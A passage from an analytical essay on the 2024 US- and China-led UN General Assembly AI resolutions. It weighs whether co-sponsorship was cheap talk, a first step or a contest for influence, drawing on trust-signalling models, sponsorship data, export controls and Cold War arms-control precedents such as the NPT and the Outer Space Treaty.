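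Copied wording alone would be weak evidence, because diplomats had been repeating similar phrases for years. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* lists earlier nonbinding texts, including principles from the OECD and the G20 in 2019, a UNESCO recommendation in 2021, and a G7 code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in late 2023. Over five years, such texts had mostly led to more nonbinding texts. The main exception was the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. It was the first binding international agreement on AI, but neither the US nor China is a member of the Council.

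A resolution can also create a body or request a report, and the people who do that work may produce proposals that governments then have to answer. The best-known precedent is probably the General Assembly's 1988 resolution on climate, which endorsed a new scientific panel four years before the first climate treaty. A permanent staff has reasons to keep working on a problem after governments lose interest. Signs of success would be a budget, regular meetings that both American and Chinese officials attend, and eventually a proposal to restrict what governments or companies do. The 2024 resolutions were a poor start because the only work they assigned was a report on capacity-building, which is unlikely to lead to limits on advanced AI.

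Officials and campaigners might also use the text at home. Shaffer and Pollack say one advantage of soft law is that government agencies, businesses and campaign groups can use it directly. The most useful sentence for campaigners is probably the call to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. GZERO Media (2024) opened its report with that call and described the Assembly as "pledging" to follow it. "Pledging" is too strong for a nonbinding request, but using the text in this way depends on people treating such requests as promises.

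If the resolution were putting pressure on governments, it would appear in lawsuits, parliamentary questions and ministry memos. The best evidence would be a government that withdrew an AI system and gave the resolution as a reason. Even then, the pressure would probably be weaker in China, where groups have much less room than American ones to sue their government or campaign openly against it.

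The fourth possibility is customary international law, which consists of rules that bind states without a treaty. Such a rule arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Shaffer and Pollack quote the legal scholar Christine Chinkin, who lists this as one way nonbinding principles can become binding. For this to happen with AI, governments would have to give up some kind of system, say that the law required it, and accuse others of breaking the law if they kept it. The two resolutions do little to bring this about, because a state that acts on encouragement isn't acting out of legal duty.

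Finally, the negotiations might make contact between the two governments routine. Diplomats who bargain with each other learn who in the other government can make decisions and what it will never accept, which should make the next negotiation quicker. If so, we would expect the same offices to meet again without a UN deadline and move on to harder subjects. Evidence that they kept meeting after a dispute about something else, or after a change of government, would be especially good.

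This seems the most promising of the five for the US and China, because it depends on two governments rather than 193 and could produce results outside the UN. The resolutions themselves also matter least here, since any long negotiation between the same people might have achieved as much.

### Building trust through small moves

Some people who see the co-sponsorships as a first step are thinking more about trust than law. The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the classic version of this idea during the Cold War and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He described it as an arms race in reverse. One side makes a conciliatory move without waiting for negotiations. If the other responds in kind, the first makes a bigger move, and so on. Matthew Bunn explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step had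 to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's demanding rules. The side that begins should publicly announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and explicitly invite the other side to reciprocate. The steps should be varied and hard to predict. The first side should take riskier steps only as the other side responds, but it should keep taking steps for a considerable time even without a response.

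The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated 1963 as a real-life trial of this approach. The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014) recounts that President Kennedy halted American nuclear tests in the atmosphere that June, and that Moscow printed his speech in full and then matched the halt. Etzioni thought the process ended partly because of its success. The Soviets began making their own offers, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, at the risk of losing control of the process. He also thought that objections from allies and an approaching election helped to end it.

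It isn't clear that anyone in the White House was following Osgood's theory. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT. But Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and the arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood points to entries for it in the catalogue of Kennedy's papers.

The 2024 co-sponsorships look a little like GRIT. China made a small friendly move in March, and the United States made one in July. Osgood's idea of an initiative was broad. It included diplomatic activity that gives the other side a model to follow, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a campus news report on one of his talks.

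Still, the co-sponsorships don't follow most of Osgood's rules. China's move was hardly unilateral, since American diplomats had spent months asking for it. Neither government announced its support in advance as part of a policy of reducing tension, and neither publicly asked for anything in return. The second step was no bigger than the first. Most importantly, neither step carried much risk. If Washington had refused to co-sponsor in July, Beijing would have been snubbed, but its resolution would still have passed.

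Two papers by the political scientist Andrew Kydd help to explain why risk matters. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) shows formally how small cooperative gestures can build trust. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version of Kydd's model with simple payoffs.

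Two governments play two rounds. The second is about the main issue, such as limits on advanced AI, and has these payoffs:

| Outcome | Benign government gets | Hostile government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round is a smaller version of the same game, with every payoff multiplied by α, the size of the first step relative to the main issue. Each government knows its own type but not the other's. Suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is benign.

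The first step builds trust only if benign governments take it and hostile ones refuse. A hostile government that takes the step to appear benign gives up α, whichever type of government it meets. In return, it has a 20% chance of fooling a benign partner and getting a payoff of 2 in the second round, which is worth 0.4 on average. It will therefore pretend to be benign if α is less than 0.4.

A benign government also takes a risk by cooperating. Compared with defecting, it loses α if the other side is hostile and gains α if the other side is benign, for an average loss of 0.6α. In return, it gets a 20% chance of mutual cooperation in the second round, which is again worth 0.4. It will therefore cooperate if α is below about 0.67.

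With these payoffs, the first step separates benign governments from hostile ones only if it matters between two-fifths and two-thirds as much as the main issue. If each side sees only a 10% chance that the other is benign, the range narrows to between a fifth and a quarter. Lower trust therefore calls for a smaller first step, but if the step matters less than a fifth as much as the main issue, hostile governments will sometimes take it too, and it becomes much less informative. Co-sponsoring a nonbinding resolution hardly matters compared with limits on advanced AI.

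A better first step might be for one government to let the other's experts test its most advanced models for dangerous abilities during a six-month trial, and to offer to extend the trial if the other government allowed the same tests on its own models. This would be risky because a hostile government could misuse the access.

When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, first steps of intermediate size worked best, as the model implies, but the effect was much smaller than expected. Players remained quite uncertain about each other even after the most credible signals, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made reassurance harder than the theory predicts, which is discouraging for Washington and Beijing. Bidgood also mentions the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who has been reliable in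 small matters will stay reliable when there is more to gain from cheating.

### When soft law leads nowhere

Some scholars think soft law often takes the place of hard law. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, regard it as a second-best substitute that states create after treaty negotiations fail. Abbott and Snidal say soft law is sometimes a "way station" to harder law, but that "often it is preferable on its own terms". If so, many governments that adopt it never mean to go further. A government could also use a resolution to resist a treaty, by saying that the UN has already dealt with the matter.

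Supporters can fairly reply that the US and China weren't about to sign an AI treaty in 2024, so the resolutions didn't displace one. The realistic alternative was probably no joint text at all. But this reply weakens if someone later makes a serious proposal for binding limits. The two governments could then cite the resolutions as a foundation for the proposal or as a reason it is unnecessary. Their choice would be much better evidence of whether the resolutions were a first step towards binding rules than anything they said in 2024.

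Shaffer and Pollack agree that soft law can develop into hard law when powerful states want roughly the same thing. But when those states disagree about how to divide the benefits and burdens, each tends to promote its own texts in whichever forum suits it, partly to undermine the other's. Soft law can then lose the flexibility that made it attractive, because governments bargain over nonbinding words almost as hard as they would over a treaty. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

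Fu Cong's use of the Chinese-led resolution against American investment restrictions was a hint of this, and it gave American negotiators a reason to be more careful about what they agreed to.

The two resolutions weren't obviously rivals, since they deal mostly with different subjects and the Assembly reaffirmed the first in the second. We would expect this if the texts complemented each other, but also if they were too vague for the disagreements to show.

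A vague declaration can do harm. In 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles for US-Soviet relations. Lipson calls the document vague and ambiguous, and says it gave the false impression that the United States agreed with the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence and competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called parts of it a "pseudoagreement".

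Cases like this are easy to overlook because people usually choose examples of successful declarations in hindsight. They start with a treaty and look for its origins, and the General Assembly adopts so many resolutions that they can nearly always find one that preceded it. If it adopts 300 a year, that is 12,000 over forty years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 50 of these each preceded a different major treaty. All 50 treaties would have a resolution in their history, but a resolution picked at random would have less than a 0.5% chance of preceding a major treaty.

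That comparison is unfair to the AI resolutions because many resolutions repeat old business or proclaim international days, and nobody expects those to lead to treaties. A fairer test would take all the declarations in which the major powers set out principles for a new danger or technology, including the failures, and count how many were followed by binding rules within, say, twenty years. Even a high rate wouldn't prove that the declarations helped, because governments already moving towards a treaty may have issued a declaration on the way.

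## The view that each state was competing for influence

Governments sometimes fight over nonbinding texts because they want their own ideas in them. The third view is that Washington and Beijing each used the General Assembly to spread a programme it had already written at home. On this view, each co-sponsored the other's resolution because refusing would have gained it nothing and might have made it look obstructive. Unlike the cheap-talk view, this one assumes that both governments cared a good deal about the wording.

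### Where each text came from

The American text began with voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that the heads of seven US AI firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made to the White House in July 2023. The commitments included testing systems before release, letting outsiders report weaknesses, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. President Biden's executive order that October required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. It also directed officials to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework" for AI, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* describes the resolution as following through on that instruction.

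Paragraph 6 of the American-led resolution encourages testing, outside reporting and content labels, all of which were in President Biden's executive order. It omits the order's requirement to share test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" was in two Assembly resolutions, which no American president can revoke. Because a resolution's wording can outlast the national policy it came from, states have a good reason to want to write the first text on a subject.

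The United States also wanted its human rights language adopted worldwide. Sullivan said the resolution made clear that protecting human rights must be central to AI, and he linked the effort to Biden's aim of restoring American leadership at the UN. China's co-sponsorship helped with both aims. American diplomats could now point out that China had backed a text emphasizing human rights, even though its own 2023 rules for generative AI ban content that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image.

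Xi Jinping launched China's programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative called for developing countries to have more say and for talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral measures to hold back other countries' AI. The US had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before the launch.

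Chinese state media tied the resolution to this initiative, as Li did in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (2024). However, the resolution kept the criticism of technology restrictions only in wording that Washington could accept. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the preamble, which notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder the development of AI. Beijing has long argued that unilateral sanctions break international law, so it could read this line as a criticism of American controls, while Washington, which considers its controls lawful, could read it as referring to something else.

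The call for a non-discriminatory business environment was more useful to Beijing. Zhang (2024) put it in the opening sentence of China Daily's report, *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, alongside the resolution's subject. The call also had supporters with no stake in the rivalry. Correa, director of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, welcomed both the call and the resolution's favourable mention of open models, which he thought could be essential for poorer countries.

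Both governments wanted to reach developing countries, which hold most of the seats in the Assembly. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) quotes Fu Cong praising the UN as a whole as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". China had good reason to prefer the UN because it belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, two of the groups that had already issued AI principles. The US could work through those groups, but if it wanted to call its principles global, it needed the Assembly to adopt them, and that required support from developing countries.

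### Why a rival would sign

Once the US had gathered dozens of co-sponsors, its resolution was almost certain to pass. China could call for a vote and lose, stay silent, or co-sponsor it. By calling for a vote, China would have opposed a text that promised help to poor countries, three months before it asked the same countries to support its own resolution. The US had a similar choice in July, when opposing the Chinese-led resolution would have made US promises of help look insincere.

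The wish to avoid seeming obstructive explains why neither government objected. It doesn't quite explain why they co-sponsored each other's resolutions, because staying silent isn't obstructive either. Russia and Cuba stayed silent in March and seem to have faced no consequences.

Supporters of the view that the two states were competing for influence need a further explanation for the co-sponsorship, and reciprocity is probably the best candidate. A government that plans to lead a resolution soon has a reason to do its rival a favour first, even if nobody makes an explicit deal. Co-sponsors can also claim some of the credit, as the US mission did when it said that negotiators had shaped the Chinese-led text to further the American approach. Reporters would also have noticed the absence of the world's other leading AI power much more than they noticed Cuba's.

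By 2024, more than fifty countries had endorsed the nonbinding US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China had not. The US wrote the declaration on its own and took it outside the UN. Fu, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department from 2018 to 2022, told reporters in July 2024 that China broadly supported the idea of a General Assembly resolution on military AI. China may therefore have objected more to the declaration's forum and authorship than to its topic, as we would expect if each state was competing for influence.

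How much a government minds looking obstructive can also change quickly. In 2025 the American delegate dissociated the US from an entire Assembly resolution, according to the United Nations meeting record. One of the delegate's two reasons was that the resolution reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the UN's set of development goals, which both AI resolutions also reaffirm. The Trump administration might well have refused to co-sponsor the same Chinese text a year later, even if its view of cooperation on AI was no different from Biden's.

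### What sponsorship measures that votes do not

Political scientists usually infer what governments want at the UN from how they vote. This method can't be applied to the AI resolutions, which passed without a vote, and it can mislead more generally. *Beyond roll-call voting* (Seabra and Mesquita, 2022) notes that only 20–30% of resolutions go to a vote, and these are disproportionately divisive. Resolutions on disarmament are about three times as likely to reach a vote as those on development.

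Seabra and Mesquita instead recorded which countries sponsored 2,518 drafts between 2009 and 2019, and when each one joined. They assume that governments sponsor a draft because they want what the text would achieve, because they want to build a relationship with the other sponsors, or both. The desire for a relationship can be strong enough that some countries that use the death penalty support resolutions against it. This makes it less puzzling that China signed a paragraph on human rights.

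To separate the drafts a country cares about from the ones it merely signs, Seabra and Mesquita use two measures. *Priority* is how early the country joined. *Ownership* is higher when a draft has fewer sponsors, since a text that nearly everyone signs says little about any one of them. They combine the two into a weight for each country and draft:

weight = 100 × priority score ÷ final number of sponsors

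The priority score is 3 for an original sponsor, 1 for a country that joined at the last opportunity, and 2 for a country that joined in between. A draft that Mexico sponsored alone gets a weight of 300. The dataset stops in 2019, but the formula is easy to apply to 2024 if we treat both rivals as having joined at the last opportunity.

| | US-led resolution (123 sponsors) | China-led resolution (143 sponsors) |
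|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| China | 0.8 | 2.1 |

By this measure, each government's own resolution mattered three times as much to it as to its rival. The formula guarantees that ratio for any first and last sponsor of the same draft, so the low weights of the late signatures are more informative than the ratio. The average draft in the dataset began with 55 sponsors and ended with about 67, which gives a last-minute signer a weight of 1.5. The AI resolutions gained far more sponsors than that between tabling and adoption, so a late signature on either is weak evidence of commitment, even compared with other late signatures at the UN.

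Counting every signature equally can also hide divisions. When Seabra and Mesquita counted them that way, a computer search for groups of countries that sponsor together found two blocs, roughly North and South. With weighted signatures, it found four, and these matched countries' shared memberships in other international organisations better than groups based on votes did. One of the four was mainly Western and included Japan, Australia and Israel, which were all original sponsors of the American-led AI draft. Another included Pakistan, Cuba and Venezuela, which were original sponsors of the Chinese-led draft. The early sponsor lists in 2024 therefore followed older patterns of co-sponsorship.

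A long list of sponsors may partly reflect the lead sponsor's power. Seabra and Mesquita tested this with a statistical model covering every pairing of a country with a draft. NATO members and countries that depended heavily on American aid or trade were more likely than others to sign after the US had. The effects for China were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The order in which countries sign can't prove influence, since allies often like the same texts anyway. Still, the possible link gives both governments a reason to treat the number of co-sponsors as a measure of influence. China Daily (2024) reported the total of more than 140 as a sign of "China's pivotal role in driving international AI collaboration".

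In *Sponsorship behaviour of the BRICS in the United Nations General Assembly*, Dijkhuizen and Onderco (2019) examined whether friendly statements between governments lead them to work together at the UN, which is close to the question about the US and China. The BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) had repeatedly promised to cooperate there. Dijkhuizen and Onderco mapped the sponsors of 633 drafts that went straight to the plenary, as both AI drafts did, and compared 2000–2010 with 2011–2018, after South Africa joined.

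The five countries form ten pairs. The number of pairs that had sponsored a resolution together rose from five to nine on economic issues and fell from eight to two on the Middle East. On human rights, all ten pairs had sponsored a resolution together in both periods, yet the five countries belonged to two camps. The five never sponsored a draft with no other sponsors. The texts they all signed were usually ones that attract very many sponsors, such as the resolution on building a better world through sport and the Olympic ideal.

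Governments that openly promised to cooperate showed little sign of it in their co-sponsorship, so the presence of two rivals among more than a hundred sponsors is weak evidence of cooperation. The BRICS countries also split over AI. Brazil and South Africa were original sponsors of the US-led draft, but Russia never co-sponsored it.

Mesquita, Martins and Seabra (2022), in *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data*, count 575 drafts that the US sponsored over ten sessions, against an average of about 875 for all members. The US signs fewer than a quarter of drafts, so it isn't signing automatically, which makes its signature a little more meaningful. It may have signed the most popular drafts much more often, though. Mesquita and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a missing name, because a country may leave a draft unsigned out of indifference.

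### Chips and investment in the same months

Outside the Assembly, the two governments were restricting each other's access to technology, materials and money throughout this period.

| Date | AI diplomacy | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | US companies make their voluntary commitments | China requires export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Biden orders limits on US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing |
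| October 2023 | Xi launches his initiative, and Biden signs his order on AI | The US tightens its controls on AI chips |
| March 2024 | The Assembly adopts the US-led resolution | Eight days later, the US revises the chip controls again |
| June–July 2024 | The Assembly adopts the China-led resolution | The US Treasury proposes detailed investment rules |
| October–December 2024 | | The Treasury completes those rules. The US restricts advanced memory chips, and China bans exports of gallium and germanium to the US |

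The October 2023 export controls restricted the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with the 2022 limits. American companies lost sales, which the US government accepted in order to slow China's progress. Co-sponsoring the Chinese resolution required no comparable sacrifice. By the logic of costly signaling, the controls are much better evidence of US priorities than the co-sponsorship.

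But they are evidence about one priority, keeping ahead of China. A government can want to stay ahead and also want its rival to test dangerous models properly. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing in almost every other area.

Whether rivalry prevents a deal depends largely on how evenly it benefits the two countries. As an invented example, suppose each government scores an agreement by its own gain minus half of its rival's. A shared method for detecting dangerous abilities in AI models, worth 4 points to each, would still score 2 for both. A transfer of technology worth 6 points to China and 2 to the US would score 5 for China but −1 for the US, so the US would refuse despite gaining something. Rivalry would therefore block lopsided deals first. A ceiling on AI training could easily be lopsided, because it might preserve the lead of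 whichever country was ahead.

The controls also affect cooperation more directly, because Washington's restriction of chips on security grounds gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that an American proposal for safety limits is another way of holding China back. Fu connected the two subjects when he said that the investment rule would divide the world over AI standards. The restrictions are fairly strong evidence against early agreement on limits to advanced AI, but much weaker evidence against agreement on, say, a warning line for accidents, which would benefit both sides.

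### How competition can still produce shared rules

A government that wants a hundred co-sponsors has to write a resolution that suits other states as well as itself. The American negotiators added language on jobs and digital connectivity in developing countries, and the Chinese negotiators accepted more language on human rights. In competing for support, both governments had to move towards what the rest of the Assembly wanted, which also brought their positions closer together.

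The Chinese-led resolution repeats most of the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and full respect for human rights. It leaves out "privacy preserving" and "responsible". Even the clause that Fu used against the Treasury asks for a fair business environment for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, combining the two governments' favourite phrases. A later drafter could start from this common text, whatever the motives behind it.

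Competing for support in the General Assembly pushes the US and China to offer the access, training and money that most members need. Few of those members have advanced AI to restrict, so the competition creates hardly any pressure for inspections or limits on the two countries that do. It might lead each country to try to offer more training programmes than the other. The countries receiving them would welcome this, but it wouldn't count as an exchange of money or information between the US and China.

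### What would tell the three readings apart

The long negotiations over wording suggest that the texts meant something to the governments that led them, but they don't show that co-sponsoring meant much. A state can co-sponsor a resolution as a serious move in a contest for influence whether or not it is willing to cooperate, so most of the evidence that it is willing has to come from its later behaviour.

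| What happens next | Cheap talk | First step | Contest for influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New UN texts on AI | Equally vague, with little effort behind them | The two governments lead drafts together and make definitions firmer | Each leads its own and resists the other's wording |
| New bodies | Few, with little to do | Both governments join and fund the same ones | Each promotes its own, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed in 2025 |
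| A rival's request that costs something | Both refuse | Both accept some | Each accepts only when refusing would lose it supporters |

The timing of signatures offers a simpler test. If the two governments were learning to cooperate, each should begin to sign the other's drafts when they are tabled, and to sign those with few other sponsors. *What do I need to say to get your signature?* (Mesquita, 2024) adds the full text of drafts from 2000 to 2020 to the sponsorship data. Researchers who extended that collection to the AI resolutions could also check whether a rival tends to sign after a real change in the text or only after many other states have signed.

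## The arms control record: when joint declarations led to treaties

Governments have had less than three years to act on the AI resolutions, while the arms control record covers sixty-five. Between 1961 and 2021, the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, backed several General Assembly resolutions on nuclear weapons, space and cyberspace. The results ranged from a treaty with inspectors to no agreement. This section also includes a resolution that Moscow supported and Washington opposed, because it shows how far a majority can get without one of the powers it wants to restrain.

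### Ireland and the spread of the bomb

General Assembly resolution 1665, adopted on 4 December 1961, is one of the best examples of a UN declaration that led to binding rules. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons, or the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire any. The first two articles of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, contain much the same bargain.

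Neither superpower sponsored the 1961 UN draft resolution *The prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons*. The UN catalogue lists Ireland as its only author. Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, had been campaigning on the issue since 1958, as the historian Mervyn O'Driscoll recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. That year Aiken had to withdraw his draft and settle for a vote on one paragraph about the danger of more nuclear states. It passed 37 to none, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet bloc voted for it and Western-aligned countries abstained.

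The obstacle was NATO's nuclear arrangements. The US kept nuclear weapons on its allies' territory, in American custody but available for the allies to use if the Soviets invaded. It was also considering a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. A ban on spreading nuclear weapons might have covered both.

Telegrams published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show how seriously NATO governments took the wording. In one, diplomats discuss the Irish text as a "moral commitment" that they might convince themselves they had escaped, but could not convince anyone else. Another concerns an earlier Irish draft that forbade only giving up *control* of weapons. Britain apparently used that word to justify voting in favour, since it left room for NATO's plans. The US government thought the distinction was artificial and doubted that it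 could defend the distinction later.

Governments don't usually worry like this about statements that commit them to nothing. Aiken's drafts were specific enough to threaten something the Americans were planning, so both their hesitation and their eventual support were informative. Neither AI resolution seems to have threatened an American or Chinese plan in this way.

American support came in 1961, after John F. Kennedy replaced Dwight Eisenhower, and Irish diplomats worked to make that support easier to give. That November Seán Ronan, an Irish delegate, told the Americans that Aiken could drop one paragraph and was narrowing the inspection clause to cover only non-nuclear states, according to a telegram in the National Security Archive (1961). Ronan explained afterwards in *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin (Dublin)* (1961) that the final draft mentioned inspection only in the preamble,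 in deference to the Soviet Union.

France still couldn't support the text and would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish suggested adopting it by acclamation, and the French reluctantly agreed. India complained that the draft didn't go far enough. The Assembly was unanimous on paper, but the reservations concealed by the procedure turned out to be informative, since France didn't join the NPT until 1992 and India never has.

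### The private bargain behind the NPT

The Irish got consensus by leaving NATO's nuclear arrangements out of the text, so countries argued about them in the treaty talks instead. Disputes over the transit and control of nuclear weapons stalled those talks for almost three years, according to the PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025).

McDonnell (2023) traces the settlement through declassified papers in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, which gave both superpowers the same reason to worry. In 1965 each proposed a draft treaty that suited its own interests. That October, the Soviet ambassador hinted privately to the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that Moscow might tolerate the American weapons already in Europe if Washington abandoned the NATO fleet.

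President Lyndon Johnson had already lost interest in the fleet, but West Germany wanted a say in its nuclear defence. A new NATO committee, the Nuclear Planning Group, gave it that say without giving it weapons. In May 1966 the head of the American disarmament agency recommended a formula that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" shared weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, set out his conditions to Rusk over dinner that October. Soviet records in the Wilson Center Digital Archive also describe Gromyko working with Rusk and with Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the UN, on the wording about alliances. By the end of the year the two sides had agreed the treaty's first article, which hardly changed before 1968.

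McDonnell concludes that rival powers are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks, and to keep cooperating, when neither expects to gain on the other, leaders are thinking years or decades ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions held for nonproliferation. Keeping the bomb from other countries gave neither superpower an edge over the other, the danger was long-term, and nobody could have built a multinational nuclear fleet in secret.

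Resolution 1665 described the bargain five years before the superpowers made it possible. It may have helped by giving them an outline that the rest of the world had already accepted, but it could not have ended the dispute over NATO on its own.

The NPT reached the fourth level of follow-through, limits on conduct that others can check, but mostly for countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union, which led its drafting. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in states that have renounced the bomb. The superpowers kept their arsenals, and Washington gave up a fleet that its president no longer wanted. McDonnell calls the treaty "a conspiracy of sorts". An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous AI models away from third parties would follow this precedent much more closely than an agreement to restrict their own models.

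### Bombs in orbit

On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884, which called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. Its sponsors were members of the Geneva disarmament committee, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The entry for the UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) records no vote. On 13 December the Assembly adopted resolution 1962, a declaration of legal principles for space drafted in the UN's outer space committee, also without a vote, according to the United Nations list of that session's resolutions. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, added new provisions to the declaration, as NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* explains, and made the orbital ban binding.

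In this case the private deal came before the resolution. In 1962 a committee of American defence, intelligence and diplomatic officials unanimously advised Kennedy against a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit (Porteous, 2025, *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*). Foreign inspectors might have exposed spy satellites whose existence was secret, and the US couldn't detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Kennedy rejected the advice and questioned whether the US had to insist on inspection every time.

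The following September, a Soviet diplomat told Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, that Moscow had been very wary of inspection too. Garthoff replied that the US wouldn't ask for inspection, and Gromyko soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. Kennedy and Gromyko then reached decisions at a meeting on 10 October, a week before the Assembly acted, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary history.

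Neither side had much reason to break this ban, even though it was unverified, because missiles on the ground could already reach the same targets. A 1963 policy paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended that the US keep such weapons out of space as long as the Soviet Union did, whether through a negotiated agreement or a tacit one. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, the American programme for bombing from satellites never got beyond the design stage. The Soviets developed a system for sending warheads partway around the Earth but abandoned it without putting any in orbit.

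The resolution mostly stated restraint that both sides were already exercising. That was still useful, because each side's restraint depended on the other's, and a public commitment made it harder to reverse course quietly. But the resolution is weak evidence that a declaration can persuade a government to give up something it wants.

The Outer Space Treaty also shows that a limit can be binding without reaching the fourth level. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which President Vladimir Putin denied. Porteous notes that the treaty has no mechanism for settling the dispute. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia proposed amendments to a General Assembly resolution that year, which the sponsors strongly opposed. The Assembly then adopted the resolution, which reaffirmed the treaty's ban and called on states not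 to develop such weapons.

### Agreed principles without disarmament

In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored UN General Assembly resolution 1722, but the disarmament it was meant to advance never happened. On 20 September the American negotiator John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin had issued joint principles for "general and complete disarmament", under which states would give up their armed forces in stages, keeping only what they needed for order at home. The two governments recommended these principles as the basis for future negotiations. The resolution welcomed the principles, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously on 20 December.

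No disarmament treaty followed. The two sides had been able to agree on principles partly because they left out the hardest one. Washington wanted inspectors to check both that each country had destroyed the agreed weapons and that the forces it kept were no larger than allowed. Moscow regarded the second check as a licence to spy. McCloy dropped that demand from the joint text but restated it in a letter the same day, and Zorin rejected it.

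Delegates knew about the gap. The Soviet delegation told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that both sides' recognition of the need for disarmament under effective international control was of the greatest importance. The American delegate warned the committee that a "gigantic task" lay ahead, including reconciling the two countries' programmes. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe was more optimistic, hoping in *Disarmament* (1961) that the principles would lead "without delay" to a ban on nuclear tests.

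Those hopes looked optimistic even then. Three weeks before McCloy and Zorin issued their statement, the Soviet Union had announced that it was resuming nuclear tests, ending a voluntary pause of almost three years, as the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. McDonnell attributes the collapse largely to disputes over verification. American officials entered the pause in 1958 believing that seismic sensors could detect Soviet cheating, but data from their own last tests suggested that cheating would be easier to hide than they had thought. They asked for many on-site inspections, Moscow refused, and by the summer of 1961 each side was negotiating mainly to blame the other for failure.

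The pause was real restraint without a treaty, but it didn't survive the suspicion that one side could cheat undetected. McCloy and Zorin had held many private talks, and those weren't enough either. In the NPT talks, by contrast, negotiators eventually agreed on a formula for the disputed point.

Progress came on narrower subjects. In a single 1963 resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed resolution 1722 and welcomed a partial test ban and a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. The ban covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. It left out underground tests, because the two sides disagreed over how to inspect them.

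Resolution 1722 did have one practical result. Its second part endorsed an eighteen-nation disarmament committee, with the US and the Soviet Union as co-chairs. Governments negotiated much of the NPT there and, after the committee had grown, the Biological Weapons Convention. This is good evidence that a resolution can matter by creating a body, even when it doesn't achieve its stated aim.

### A majority without the West

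On 24 November 1961, ten days before it adopted the Irish text, the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter and be a crime against humanity. Ethiopia and a group of other African and Asian states sponsored the declaration, resolution 1653. It passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly record for the *Declaration on the prohibition of the use of nuclear and thermo-nuclear weapons*). Support had slipped since the committee vote, which was 60 to 16, with 25 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *1063rd Plenary Meeting*, 1961).

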